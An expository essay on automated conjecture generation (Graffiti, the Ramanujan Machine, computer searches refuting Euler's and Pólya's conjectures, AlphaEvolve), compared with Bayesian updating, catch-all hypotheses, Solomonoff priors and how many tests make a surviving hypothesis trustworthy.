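A computer can easily produce endless mathematical statements, but most are worthless. In the late 1950s, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that printed so many statements of logic within a few hours that he did not try to analyse them (Larson and Van Cleemput, 2015, *Automated Conjecturing I*).

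Graffiti, which the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s, was more selective. It made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It stored a list of numerical properties for each graph in its collection and formed inequalities between these properties. It dropped any inequality that failed for a stored graph. Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs at a time, according to DeLaVina's *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*. More than half of the program consisted of rules for deleting inequalities that were true but trivial.

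From about 1991, Graffiti also required each new conjecture to improve on the existing ones for at least one stored graph. For example, suppose the task is to find upper limits for the average distance between two points of a graph, where distance means the number of lines on the shortest route. The candidates use four properties:

- The *independence number* is the largest number of points one can choose with no two of them joined.
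- The *radius* is the distance from the most central point to the point farthest from it.
- The *minimum degree* is the smallest number of lines that meet at any point.
- The *diameter* is the greatest distance between any two points.

The store contains a triangle, a row of four points, and a star in which four points are each joined to a fifth. The last column shows a graph that is not yet in the store.

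| | Triangle | Row | Star | Tree with 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average distance | 1 | 1.67 | 1.6 | 3.05 |
| Independence number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Radius | 1 | 2 | 1 (fails) | – |
| Radius plus minimum degree | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 (fails) |
| Diameter | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The independence number is a correct limit for all three stored graphs, so the program keeps it. The radius fails for the star, so the program rejects it. The radius plus the minimum degree is correct for all three graphs, and its limit of 2 for the star is closer than the independence number's limit of 4, so the program keeps it too. The diameter is also correct for all three, but the program drops it because it gives no stored graph a closer limit than the two conjectures already kept.

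In the early 2000s, DeLaVina reran the 1980s version of Graffiti with 164 graphs. It found 4,214 inequalities that held for every stored graph, and its rules reduced these to 115. One was the conjecture that a graph's average distance is at most its radius plus its minimum degree. DeLaVina sent colleagues and students a selection that included this conjecture, and Bill Waller soon found a counterexample.

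The tree in the last column is one such counterexample. Its central point is joined to four others, each of which is joined to four more. The distances between its 210 pairs of points total 640, an average of 3.05, but its radius is 2 and its minimum degree is 1. A smaller tree of the same kind, with threes in place of the fours, has an average distance of only 2.77 and satisfies the conjecture.

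With the larger tree in the store, the program will not make the same conjecture again. Adding the tree also changes which conjectures count as improvements. The program now accepts the conjecture that the average distance is at most the diameter, because the diameter gives the closest limit for the star. A person still has to recognise that this conjecture is trivial, since an average cannot exceed the largest distance.

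One counterexample often refutes several similar conjectures. In another of DeLaVina's runs, DeLaVina examined only some of the first 30 conjectures on a list of 132 and found nine new graphs. Adding them reduced the list to 94. Fajtlowicz preferred to add one graph at a time because he thought he learned more that way.

Graffiti's conjectures had led to about eighty papers by 2004. Fan Chung proved that a graph's average distance never exceeds its independence number, and Paul Erdős, Michael Saks and Vera Sós proved the same of its radius. In *On some conjectures of Graffiti* (1998), Bollobás and Riordan proved one other conjecture and disproved four. The number of papers reflects Fajtlowicz's selection as well as the program's output, because he chose which conjectures to announce and held back many that he feared were trivial.

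Graffiti would have rejected many of its false conjectures if its store had held more graphs. Brewster, Dinneen and Faber (1995), in *A computational attack on the conjectures of Graffiti*, tested about 200 of the program's conjectures on all the graphs with up to ten points, more than 12 million in total, and refuted over 40. Six failed only for the graph with two points and one line, which was not in Graffiti's store. These six might be true for all graphs with at least three points, although Lakatos would have wanted a proof that explained the restriction.

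A small number of counterexamples can also be misleading. Four other conjectures each had fewer than ten among the 12 million graphs, but Brewster and colleagues found patterns in these counterexamples that they could extend to infinitely many larger graphs.

### Formulas for e and π

The Ramanujan Machine, a project at the Technion in Israel, searches for formulas for constants such as e and π. Its name refers to the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who wrote down many formulas without proofs. The project looks mainly for *continued fractions*, in which each denominator contains another fraction, without end. Here is an example for e, which is about 2.71828:

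e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

Stopping after one, two, three or four whole numbers gives 3, 2.75, 2.7222 and 2.71875.

The project's main search method has four steps:

1. List continued fractions whose numbers follow simple rules, such as 3, 4, 5 and so on, and calculate their values.
2. List simple expressions that contain the constant, such as e/(e − 2), and calculate their values.
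3. Use a lookup table to find values that appear on both lists, to about ten digits.
4. Calculate the matching values to many more digits, and drop any pair that no longer agrees.

*The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) describes checking matches to as many as 2,000 digits. The extra digits are necessary because long lists produce matches by chance. Two lists of a million values each form a trillion pairs. If two unrelated values have a 1 in 10 billion chance of agreeing to ten digits, about a hundred of those pairs will do so. A chance match to 2,000 digits is practically impossible.

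Some near misses, however, are not due to chance. The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 but not equal to it, and number theory explains why they are so close. Checking a formula to many digits therefore gives strong evidence for it but does not prove it.

Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2021), in *Generating conjectures on fundamental constants with the Ramanujan Machine*, reported dozens of known and new formulas for constants including e, π, Catalan's constant and values of the Riemann zeta function. They acknowledged that some of the formulas were simple to prove in retrospect.

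The formula for e above shows how simple such a proof can be. Stopping after *m* whole numbers always gives exactly

1 + 1 + 1/2! + 1/3! + … + 1/*m*! + 1/(*m* × *m*!)

where *m*! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *m*. For *m* = 3, this is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/18 = 2.7222, as before. Everything except the last term belongs to a standard series for e that Euler knew, and the last term shrinks to zero as *m* grows. The continued fraction is therefore the old series in another form.

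Critics objected that many of the project's formulas were of this kind. Mathematicians traced a large number of them to a single algebraic observation, from which a computer can generate and prove infinitely many more. According to the project's Ramanujan Machine website, two contributors discovered a formula in March 2021 that was found a month later in the appendix of a textbook. *Some conjectural continued fractions* had already reported formulas from a similar search, which calculated millions of random continued fractions, matched them with known constants and checked the matches to more digits.

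These objections concern the formulas' novelty, not their truth. Calculating more digits can expose a false formula, but it can't show whether a true one has already been published or follows easily from known results. Some of the project's conjectures took years to prove. *A Formal Proof of a Continued Fraction Conjecture for π* (2026) proved one of them and found that it, too, was rooted in classical theory.

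### Euler's conjecture about powers

A search for a counterexample needs only one success. In the eighteenth century, Euler conjectured that for any *n* above 2, at least *n* *n*th powers are needed to add up to another *n*th power. For fifth powers, this means that four are never enough. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, refuted it in a paper of two sentences. A direct search on a CDC 6600, the fastest computer of its time, had found that

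27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which anyone can check by hand. Lander and Parkin also reported that this is the smallest example, which is harder to check because it requires ruling out every smaller possibility. There are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers below 144, allowing repeats, so the search was small even for 1966.

The result left open whether three fourth powers can add up to a fourth power. Noam Elkies found an example in 1988, using the theory of elliptic curves to narrow the search. Roger Frye then used a computer to find the smallest example, 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose three numbers below 422,481, so Lander and Parkin's computer could not have tried them all in a reasonable time.

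### Pólya's conjecture about prime factors

In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya compared how many whole numbers have an even number of prime factors with how many have an odd number, counting repeated factors. For example, 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three prime factors, and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. Up to 10, the two groups are the same size, with 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 in the even group (1 has zero prime factors) and 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 in the odd group. Pólya conjectured that the even group is never larger than the odd group when one counts up to any number greater than 1.

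By 1960 computers had confirmed the conjecture up to a million, but Brian Haselgrove had already proved in 1958 that it fails infinitely often, without identifying any number at which it does. The difference in size between the two groups behaves roughly like a sum of many waves, which mathematicians can calculate from the Riemann zeta function. Usually the waves partly cancel, but occasionally enough peaks coincide to put the even group ahead. Haselgrove found that this happens near 10³⁶¹, a number far too large to reach by counting.

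Lehman (1960), in *On Liouville's Function*, used the same waves to look for a smaller counterexample. Counting the factors of every number up to a billion would have taken his computer at least 1,000 hours. Instead, he calculated an approximate sum of the waves for numbers between about 270,000 and 970 million, and saw that it rose sharply near 905 million. This calculation could rely on several assumptions that he could not prove, including the Riemann hypothesis, because he used it only to decide where to look.

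He also derived a formula for the exact difference between the groups at a single number, which took about 16 minutes to compute. The seventh number he tried, 906,400,000, was a counterexample. He then factored the numbers in a nearby range and found a smaller counterexample, 906,180,359, but he could not say whether it was the smallest.

Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, settled this by checking every number up to a billion and found the first failure at 906,150,257. The odd group is always strictly larger from 587 up to 906,150,255, so checking only the first 900 million numbers would have revealed no exception.

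Tracking the size of the odd group's lead would not have helped anyone foresee the counterexample either. The lead fell as low as 1,497 between 100 million and 200 million, but never below 3,158 between 800 million and 900 million, so the conjecture might have seemed safer in the later range. The even group was ahead little more than six million numbers after the end of that range.

Random checks would probably have missed the failures too. Tanaka's counts imply that the conjecture fails at about 305,000 of the first billion numbers, or 0.03 per cent, so someone who tested 1,000 of those billion numbers at random would have about a one in four chance of finding a failure.

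A related sum keeps the same sign for much longer. For each number *k*, it adds 1/*k*, rather than 1, if *k* has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and subtracts 1/*k* if it has an odd number. Haselgrove proved that this sum also changes sign infinitely often. *Sign changes in sums of the Liouville function* (2007) announced a large computation that found the first number at which the sum is negative, about 72 trillion.

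A finite check cannot prove a statement about infinitely many cases without an argument that covers the rest. For the four-colour theorem, discharging reduced infinitely many maps to a finite list of configurations. There was no such argument for Pólya's conjecture. Certificates can show that a computer made no mistake in the cases it checked, but they do not prove anything about the others.

### When language models became the generator

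Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. In both systems, a large language model, a program trained to predict text, proposes candidates by writing variations on earlier computer programs. A separate program runs each candidate and scores the result, and the best candidates become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which asked for an object with the best possible score, such as the densest packing of shapes. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

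## How the method differs from Bayesian updating over a fixed set

Bayesian updating gives each hypothesis a probability and changes it as data arrive, instead of keeping or discarding the hypothesis outright. When the list of hypotheses is fixed, updating can give a high probability to one that a simple test would refute.

### Moving probability around a list

The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before taking account of the data, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability that the data would occur if the hypothesis were true. For a finite list of hypotheses that exclude one another, Bayes' rule is:

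posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood of H) / (the sum of prior × likelihood for every hypothesis on the list)

Dividing by the total makes the posteriors add up to 1, so whatever probability one hypothesis loses, others on the list gain. A hypothesis not on the list has a prior of zero, and no data can raise it because zero times any likelihood is zero.

If every hypothesis fully determines what will happen, each likelihood is 1 or 0, and updating is the same as elimination. In Wason's game, the probability of each refuted rule would drop to zero, and the surviving rules would keep their relative probabilities. Identification by enumeration would then amount to holding the most probable surviving hypothesis, provided the list ran from most to least probable.

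The two approaches differ when the hypotheses give every possible result a nonzero probability. Suppose a machine prints 100 results that alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. An investigator considers three hypotheses, equally likely at first. Under all three, the results are independent, like coin tosses, but the probability of a 1 is 0.3 under the first, 0.5 under the second and 0.7 under the third.

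The first two results, 0 and 1, have a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the middle hypothesis, 0.5, and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under each of the others. Dividing by the total of 0.67 gives posteriors of 0.37 for the middle hypothesis and 0.31 for each of the others. Every further pair of results multiplies the likelihoods by the same amounts, so the middle hypothesis's lead keeps growing.

| Results so far | Posterior of 0.5 | Posterior of 0.3 (and of 0.7) | Chance under 0.5 that every result differs from the one before |
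|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 1 in 512 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 1 in 524,288 |
| 50 | 0.975 | 0.012 | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ |

After 100 results, the investigator is almost certain of the 0.5 hypothesis, although 99 changes in a row have a probability of only 2⁻⁹⁹ under it. The arithmetic is correct. All three hypotheses treat the results as independent, so their likelihoods depend only on the number of 0s and 1s, not their order, and the 0.5 hypothesis best fits fifty of each.

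The sum in Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem either. It is only about 3 × 10⁻³¹, but it would be the same for any other sequence of fifty 0s and fifty 1s, including ones that look random.

### A test for independence

In the generate-test-refute loop, an investigator can test each of the three hypotheses without comparing it with the others. If the results are independent and 0 and 1 are equally likely, the number of changes in 100 results is between 30 and 69 more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The observed 99 changes refute that hypothesis. Strict alternation is even less likely if the probability of a 1 is 0.3 or 0.7, so the other two hypotheses are also refuted and none remain.

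The failure also suggests a refinement. Successive results differed too often, so each result may depend on the one before. The investigator can widen the hypothesis space to include rules with memory, such as "the next result differs from the last with probability 0.99", and test them on new results.

A low probability alone does not refute a hypothesis, because every particular sequence of 100 results has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the 0.5 hypothesis. Anyone who looks hard enough at a random sequence will find something odd in it. The number of changes is a fair test because an investigator could have chosen it before seeing the data.

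### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that updating would have worked well with a better list. Under the memory rule, the first result has a probability of 0.5 and the 99 changes have a probability of 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.37, so the likelihood is 0.185, about 2 × 10²⁹ times the likelihood under the 0.5 hypothesis. Even with a prior of 10⁻²⁰, the memory rule would have ended up about 7 billion times as probable as the 0.5 hypothesis. It would have become the more probable of the two after 66 changes, or after 19 with a prior of one in a million.

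The Bayesian does not have to guess the figure 0.99 either. The list can include a family of rules in which the probability of a change takes any value from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely at first. Averaged over the family, the probability of 99 changes in a row is 1/100, and the data favour the family over a fixed probability of 0.5 by about 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.

Adding such a family does little harm when it turns out to be unnecessary. If 50 of the 99 steps had been changes, the data would have favoured 0.5 over the family by about 8 to 1. The family's average likelihood is lower because most of its rules predict far more or far fewer changes. So a Bayesian can start with a broad list and still prefer the simpler hypothesis when the data support it.

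This fully answers the alternating example, but a broader list can fail in the same way. Suppose the machine prints 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. The first 100 results contain 49 changes, almost exactly what independent results would give. The family of memory rules does not help, and the Bayesian again becomes confident of 0.5. The test that counts changes would also miss the pattern. The investigator needs another test, which compares each result with the one two places earlier and finds that they always differ.

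Bayesian updating depends on the choice of hypotheses, while the loop depends on the choice of tests. A test can have an advantage because it can show that something is wrong before anyone has specified the right hypothesis.

### Elimination by degrees

Some philosophers regard Bayesian updating as a form of elimination itself. Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, bases this view on a version of Bayes' rule that compares two hypotheses:

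posterior of A / posterior of B = (likelihood of A / likelihood of B) × (prior of A / prior of B)

If A's likelihood becomes tiny compared with B's, the ratio on the left approaches zero. A's posterior must approach zero too, because B's posterior cannot be more than 1. Hawthorne calls this effective refutation.

He also shows that such refutations can be expected. If B is true and A makes different predictions, then with enough evidence the likelihood ratio will very probably get as close to zero as one likes, whatever the priors. For example, suppose the rule with a 0.99 probability of change is true and its rival is strict alternation. Each new result has a 1 in 100 chance of repeating the last one, and a single repeat refutes strict alternation. The chance of refuting it is therefore 63 per cent within 100 new results and over 99 per cent within 500.

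The guarantee applies only if one of the two hypotheses is true. In the original example, the ratio of 0.3 to 0.5 also shrinks towards zero, even though both hypotheses are false.

The priors can be quite vague. Suppose someone knows only that 0.3 was initially between a tenth and ten times as plausible as 0.5. The 100 results divide that ratio by about 6,100, so the posterior probability of 0.3 is at most 0.0016 times that of 0.5.

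Probabilities also preserve the strength of the evidence, which a verdict of "refuted" or "not refuted" loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates this with the solar eclipse of 1919, when two British groups measured how far the Sun bends starlight. General relativity predicted 1.75 arcseconds, while Newton's theory predicted 0.875 if gravity acts on light.

| Group | Measured bending | Error of Newton's prediction | Error of Einstein's prediction | Likelihood ratio in favour of Einstein |
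|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddington | 1.61 ± 0.31 | 2.4 times the stated uncertainty | 0.5 times | 15 |
| Crommelin | 1.98 ± 0.12 | 9.2 times | 1.9 times | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

If physicists had discarded any theory whose prediction was wrong by more than twice the stated uncertainty, Eddington's result alone would have eliminated Newton's theory on evidence of only 15 to 1, and Crommelin's would have nearly eliminated general relativity. The figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ is too precise, because calculating it requires assuming that measurement errors follow a bell curve even nine times the stated uncertainty from the centre, which nobody could have checked. A second telescope at Crommelin's site gave about 0.9, close to Newton's value, but the astronomers gave it little weight because the images were out of focus.

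Hawthorne points out that doubtful evidence is easy to remove in Bayesian updating. Each independent observation multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, so if an instrument turns out to be faulty, dividing the odds by that ratio removes the observation's effect. An investigator who eliminates hypotheses can restore the ones that faulty evidence ruled out only by keeping a record of why each one failed.

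A low prior can also delay acceptance of a true hypothesis for a long time. Hawthorne gives the example of continental drift. The coastlines, rocks and species of Africa and South America match far better than one would expect if the continents had always been where they are now. Geologists still largely dismissed the theory until the 1960s because they knew of no plausible way for continents to move. The theory recovered from its low prior once they had found a mechanism.

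### Whether a refutation needs a rival

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, uses the Bayesian approach to reinterpret Popper. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had argued in 1939 that evidence always supports one hypothesis relative to another, and he measured that support by the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses, now called the *Bayes factor*. If a hypothesis has adjustable quantities, as the family of memory rules does, the data's probability under it is an average over their possible values. Costa combines this with Popper's idea of refutation and concludes that data never refute a theory in isolation, and that a theory is eliminated when its posterior probability becomes negligible compared with a rival's.

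Costa applies this to Le Verrier's two proposed planets. For Neptune, the Bayes factor in favour of an unseen planet is

exp(½ × *z*² × λ/(1 + λ)) / √(1 + λ)

Here *z* measures how closely the errors in Uranus's predicted positions match the pattern the planet would cause, and λ measures how large the planet's effect might be compared with the measurement errors. If λ is 100 and *z* is 1, the factor is 0.16, so the data count against the planet by about 6 to 1. At the same λ, the data favour the planet by about 9 to 1 if *z* is 3 and by about 24,000 to 1 if *z* is 5. An extra planet therefore makes Newton's theory more credible only if it explains enough to outweigh the added flexibility. Costa says the factor for the real data was extremely large but gives no figure.

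General relativity predicts the unexplained shift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit without any adjustment, and the measurement has an uncertainty of about 0.5. Costa assumes that an unseen planet near the Sun could have caused a shift of typically up to about 20 in either direction, which gives a Bayes factor of about 400 in favour of general relativity. Costa then treats astronomers' failure to find the planet as a measurement that its effect is zero, with an uncertainty of 5, which raises the factor to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

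That figure depends heavily on the chosen uncertainty. Raising the uncertainty from 5 to 10 reduces the factor to about 2 million. General relativity is still strongly favored, but the calculation does not establish by how much.

Costa's account explains why astronomers gave up Newton's theory in favour of Einstein's, but explains less well why they looked for a new theory in the first place. Mercury's shift had been a recognised problem since 1859, more than fifty years before general relativity existed. Similarly, 99 changes in a row are a good reason to reject all three coin-tossing hypotheses before anyone has proposed a memory rule. A test for independence is designed to detect a general kind of alternative, too many or too few changes, but it doesn't require a rival hypothesis that assigns a probability to each result.

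Costa also claims to resolve Duhem's problem by treating a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions as a single model and comparing whole models. Laudan (1997) had already argued in *How About Bust?* that the Bayesian treatment of the problem does not solve it.

Updating still can't decide between two models that give the alternating results the same likelihood. Suppose that in one, the machine has a memory, and in the other, the machine is fine but a faulty recorder writes 0 and 1 in turn. Updating raises both far above the 0.5 model but leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the priors. To decide between them, someone has to test the recorder separately.

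### A catch-all for everything else

One way to avoid giving unlisted hypotheses a probability of zero is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, which states that none of the listed hypotheses is true. However, the catch-all's likelihood is hard to specify.

Suppose the investigator gives the catch-all a prior of 1 per cent and each of the three coin-tossing hypotheses 33 per cent. The probability of 100 alternating results under the catch-all depends on the details of hypotheses that nobody has yet described. If the catch-all makes every sequence equally likely, that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as for 0.5, and the catch-all ends up with a posterior of only about 3 per cent. But if one part in 10²⁰ of the catch-all's probability belongs to the memory rule, the catch-all ends up about 70 million times as probable as 0.5.

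Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, calls the question of how probable the evidence is under the catch-all hypothesis "utterly intractable", because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science. He avoids it by comparing only two theories at a time. Their posteriors share a denominator, which contains the catch-all term, so dividing one posterior by the other cancels it.

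He illustrates the comparison with Galileo's observation that Venus has phases like the Moon's. The observation has a likelihood of 1 under Copernicus's theory and 0 under Ptolemy's, so it eliminates Ptolemy's theory whatever other theories may exist. But its likelihood is also 1 under Tycho Brahe's theory, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, so eliminating Ptolemy's theory did not show that Copernicus's was right.

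The same limitation applies to the machine. Whatever the catch-all contains, 0.5 is about 6,100 times as probable as 0.3, but its absolute probability could still be high or tiny. Salmon's solution gives up this absolute probability, the main thing updating seemed to offer beyond elimination.

Hawthorne expects the catch-all to matter less as scientists describe more of the alternatives, because each new hypothesis takes some of the catch-all's prior. A long failure to find alternatives might also count as evidence that few exist. But a small prior does not make the catch-all safe to ignore, as the memory rule shows. Hawthorne accepts that when scientists cannot survey all the important alternatives, they can usually only compare hypotheses in pairs.

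### Adding a theory after the data

Earman described giving a newly proposed theory a probability by "shaving off" part of the catch-all's prior. He worried that later theories would receive smaller and smaller priors, until they had no real chance.

In 2016 the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea into what they called *open-minded Bayesianism*. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, compare its main versions:

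- In the silent version, all probabilities assume that the truth is on the current list. A new theory receives any posterior the investigator chooses, and the older ones shrink in proportion. If the memory rule receives 0.9, the three coin-tossing hypotheses share the remaining 0.1 in the same ratios as before.
- In the hybrid version, the new theory receives a prior from the catch-all's reserve, and the investigator recalculates everything as if the theory had been on the list from the start. If the memory rule receives a prior of 0.001, the old data make it overwhelmingly probable at once.

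The hybrid version repairs the alternating example, but it also rewards theories made up to fit the data. Suppose a fair coin gives 100 irregular results, and someone then proposes that the coin was bound to give exactly those results and that the next one will be a 1 with probability 0.9. This theory has a likelihood of 1, so even with a prior of 10⁻²⁰ it would become about 40 billion times as probable as the true hypothesis, for the same reason that the memory rule would have won. *Inductive Logic* notes that anyone can construct such theories for any body of evidence, and that only a low prior can count against them.

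New results will soon weaken this theory, but someone can then propose another. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that such theories can keep the investigator's predictions wrong forever, even when the true hypothesis is on the list and the reserve is limited. Suppose the first made-up theory receives half the reserve, the next a quarter, and so on. Waiting one toss longer each time makes up for the halved prior, because each extra toss doubles the advantage of a theory that fits the past perfectly. The new theories therefore get too much probability, whereas Earman feared they would get too little.

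If the number of new theories is finite, the problem eventually goes away. For an endless series, Sterkenburg and de Heide propose that a new theory should gain no support from old data. They set its likelihood on past results equal to the probability the investigator had already given those results, so it starts with only its share of the reserve. A memory rule that starts at 1 per cent would then need seven more changes to overtake 0.5. This is close to the loop's requirement that a repaired hypothesis make a successful new prediction. The drawback is that 99 striking results no longer count in favour of the rule that explains them.

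### A prior for every computable hypothesis

A more ambitious solution is to put every hypothesis on the list from the start. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. A program that is *n* binary digits long receives a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more. (No complete program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.)

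This prior handles theories made up to fit the data as well as theories missing from the set. A program that lists 100 irregular results needs roughly 100 binary digits, so its prior weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ cancels the advantage of its perfect fit. A program that alternates 0 and 1 can be much shorter. If it takes 20 digits, its prior weight is about one in a million. Each correct prediction doubles that weight relative to the theory that gives every result a probability of 0.5, so the two weights are about equal after 20 results.

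But no computer can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly. That would require knowing which programs will eventually produce the observed results, and it follows from Turing's proof about halting that no general method can determine this. Running more programs for longer improves the approximation, but nobody can tell in general how close it is. The priors also depend on the programming language. If the alternating program needs 20 more binary digits in another language, its prior is about a million times smaller.

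In an argument published in 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why no computable prior can do the same job. For any computable method of predicting the next result from the earlier ones, we can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s by calculating the method's prediction at each step and writing down the result with the lower predicted probability, or 0 if the two are equally likely. The method never gives the actual result a probability above one half. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can run the method and follow this recipe.

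This recipe produces the alternating sequence when applied to the three coin-tossing hypotheses. At first 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the recipe gives 0. That 0 raises the probability of the 0.3 hypothesis, which makes 1 less likely than 0, so the recipe gives 1. Then 0 and 1 are equally likely again, and the cycle repeats.

Broadening the computable list only makes the sequence that defeats updating more complicated. That sequence must have a prior of zero, because updating would otherwise have learned to predict it. The argument also applies to the generate-test-refute loop, because a program that runs the loop and predicts from its current surviving hypothesis is itself a computable method. Some computable sequence will therefore defeat it at every step.

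### Checking the model from outside

Many statisticians leave the list of hypotheses incomplete and check it separately. Sterkenburg and de Heide say that an investigator would presumably look for new hypotheses only when the current ones fit badly, but their theory does not cover how to detect a bad fit.

In 1980 the statistician George Box divided statistical work into *estimation* and *criticism*. In estimation, a statistician assumes that a model is right and uses Bayes' rule to estimate its unknown quantities. In criticism, the statistician checks whether the data are surprising under the whole model. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued that good Bayesian practice already works this way and has more in common with Popper's philosophy than with the usual picture of Bayesian reasoning. In their view, the posterior does not show how likely the model is to be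 true. They recommended fitting a model, simulating new data from it, comparing these with the real data, and changing the model if the two differ in an important way.

For the alternating results, the fitted model puts almost all its weight on the 0.5 hypothesis. Simulated sets of 100 tosses would contain about 50 changes, usually between 40 and 60, and none would come near the 99 in the real data. But an investigator who compared only the number of 1s would see nothing wrong, because the real data has 50 and the simulations would have about 50. The check therefore depends on choosing the right feature to compare, and the loop similarly depends on choosing the right test.

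This procedure is the generate-test-refute loop with Bayesian estimation inside it. It goes outside Bayes' rule because the decision to abandon a model does not come from comparing posteriors. A strict Bayesian can object that the procedure has no rule for how bad a fit justifies abandoning a model, or for choosing the next one. Both are matters of judgement in the generate-test-refute loop too.

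### Differences of principle and of practice

Bayesian updating over a fixed list cannot reject every hypothesis on it, because the posteriors must add up to 1 even if all the hypotheses are hopeless. Refutation can leave the list empty. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of these", would remove this difference if anyone could give it a likelihood, but there is no general answer to Salmon's objection to doing so.

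The other difference in principle is that Bayesian updating requires a prior for every hypothesis and a likelihood for every result, while refutation requires only that a hypothesis make some possible result extremely unlikely. That requirement is easier to meet, but it also means that refutation can't show how much better one surviving hypothesis is than another.

Most of the remaining differences are matters of practice. Someone who eliminates hypotheses can set strict thresholds for rejection, keep records and reconsider earlier rejections, which retains much of the information that probabilities preserve. A Bayesian can use broad families of hypotheses and check them against the data. The better approach depends mainly on the problem. When the list is known to be complete and the data are noisy, as in a search for one faulty part among twenty, updating wastes less evidence and is less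 likely to reject the true hypothesis by accident. When the list may be incomplete, the investigator also has to test whether the best hypothesis on it is adequate.

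## How much a surviving hypothesis is worth

A false hypothesis can survive a search by luck, or because the search never considered the true one. An investigator can calculate how many tests it takes to make survival by luck unlikely, but no similar calculation exists for the risk that the search left out the true hypothesis.

### Lucky survivors

Suppose a million people guess the results of a series of coin tosses. Each toss eliminates about half of those who remain. After 20 tosses, an average of 1,000,000/2²⁰ = 0.95 people still have a perfect record, and there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one person does. After 30 tosses, the average is only 0.001. Twenty correct guesses in a row would therefore be astonishing from one person chosen in advance, but not from someone picked afterwards as the best of a million guessers.

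Many false hypotheses do better than guessing. A rule that is wrong in one case out of ten will pass most tests. Call the share of cases in which a hypothesis makes a wrong prediction its *error rate*, and call a hypothesis bad if its error rate is at least ε (epsilon). If the investigator picks the test cases at random, the risk of a bad survivor has a simple upper limit:

1. A bad hypothesis passes one test with probability at most 1 − ε, so it passes *m* independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*.
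2. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this probability is at most e^(−ε*m*).
3. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With *N* hypotheses in the space, the chance that any bad one passes every test is therefore at most *N* × e^(−ε*m*).
4. To keep this chance to δ (delta) or less, it is enough that *m* is at least (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))/ε, where ln is the natural logarithm.

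This is a basic result in Leslie Valiant's model of learning. For a million hypotheses, an error rate of 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk, it gives (13.816 + 2.996)/0.1 = 168.1, so 169 tests are enough. The table uses the same error rate and risk.

| Hypotheses in the space | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 169 |
| 1 trillion | 307 |
| 2⁸¹ (any collection of the 81 cards) | 592 |

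The number of tests grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of *N*. A trillion hypotheses take a million times as long to list as a million do, but require less than twice as many tests. The last row still requires over seven times as many tests as there are cards, which confirms that this space is too wide to be useful.

*N* counts every hypothesis the search could have chosen, not just those it tried. The program BACON tried only three formulas before it found Kepler's third law, but other data would have led it to other formulas, so *N* includes those too.

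A false hypothesis with a very low error rate is hard to refute by random testing. An investigator would need nearly 10,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding an exception to Pólya's conjecture among the first billion numbers.

The 5 per cent risk is a limit on how often a search of this kind will leave a bad survivor, not the probability that a particular survivor is bad. That probability depends on whether the space contained anything better. For example, if every hypothesis in the space is bad, any survivor will be bad.

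### Data that have already helped to choose the hypothesis

In Wason's game, the player added "any three rising numbers" to the list because 3, 10, 17 fitted the hidden rule. That triple could not refute the new rule, because the player had chosen the rule to fit it. The later triples 1, 4, 9 and 6, 4, 2 did test the new rule, because they could have refuted it.

Data that shaped a hypothesis still provide some evidence for it. In the table, passing 169 tests after a search through a million hypotheses gives the same protection as passing 30 with a single hypothesis chosen in advance. The other 139 tests compensate for the search. But people rarely know how many hypotheses they would have been willing to consider, and without that number, *N*, they cannot work out how many extra tests they need.

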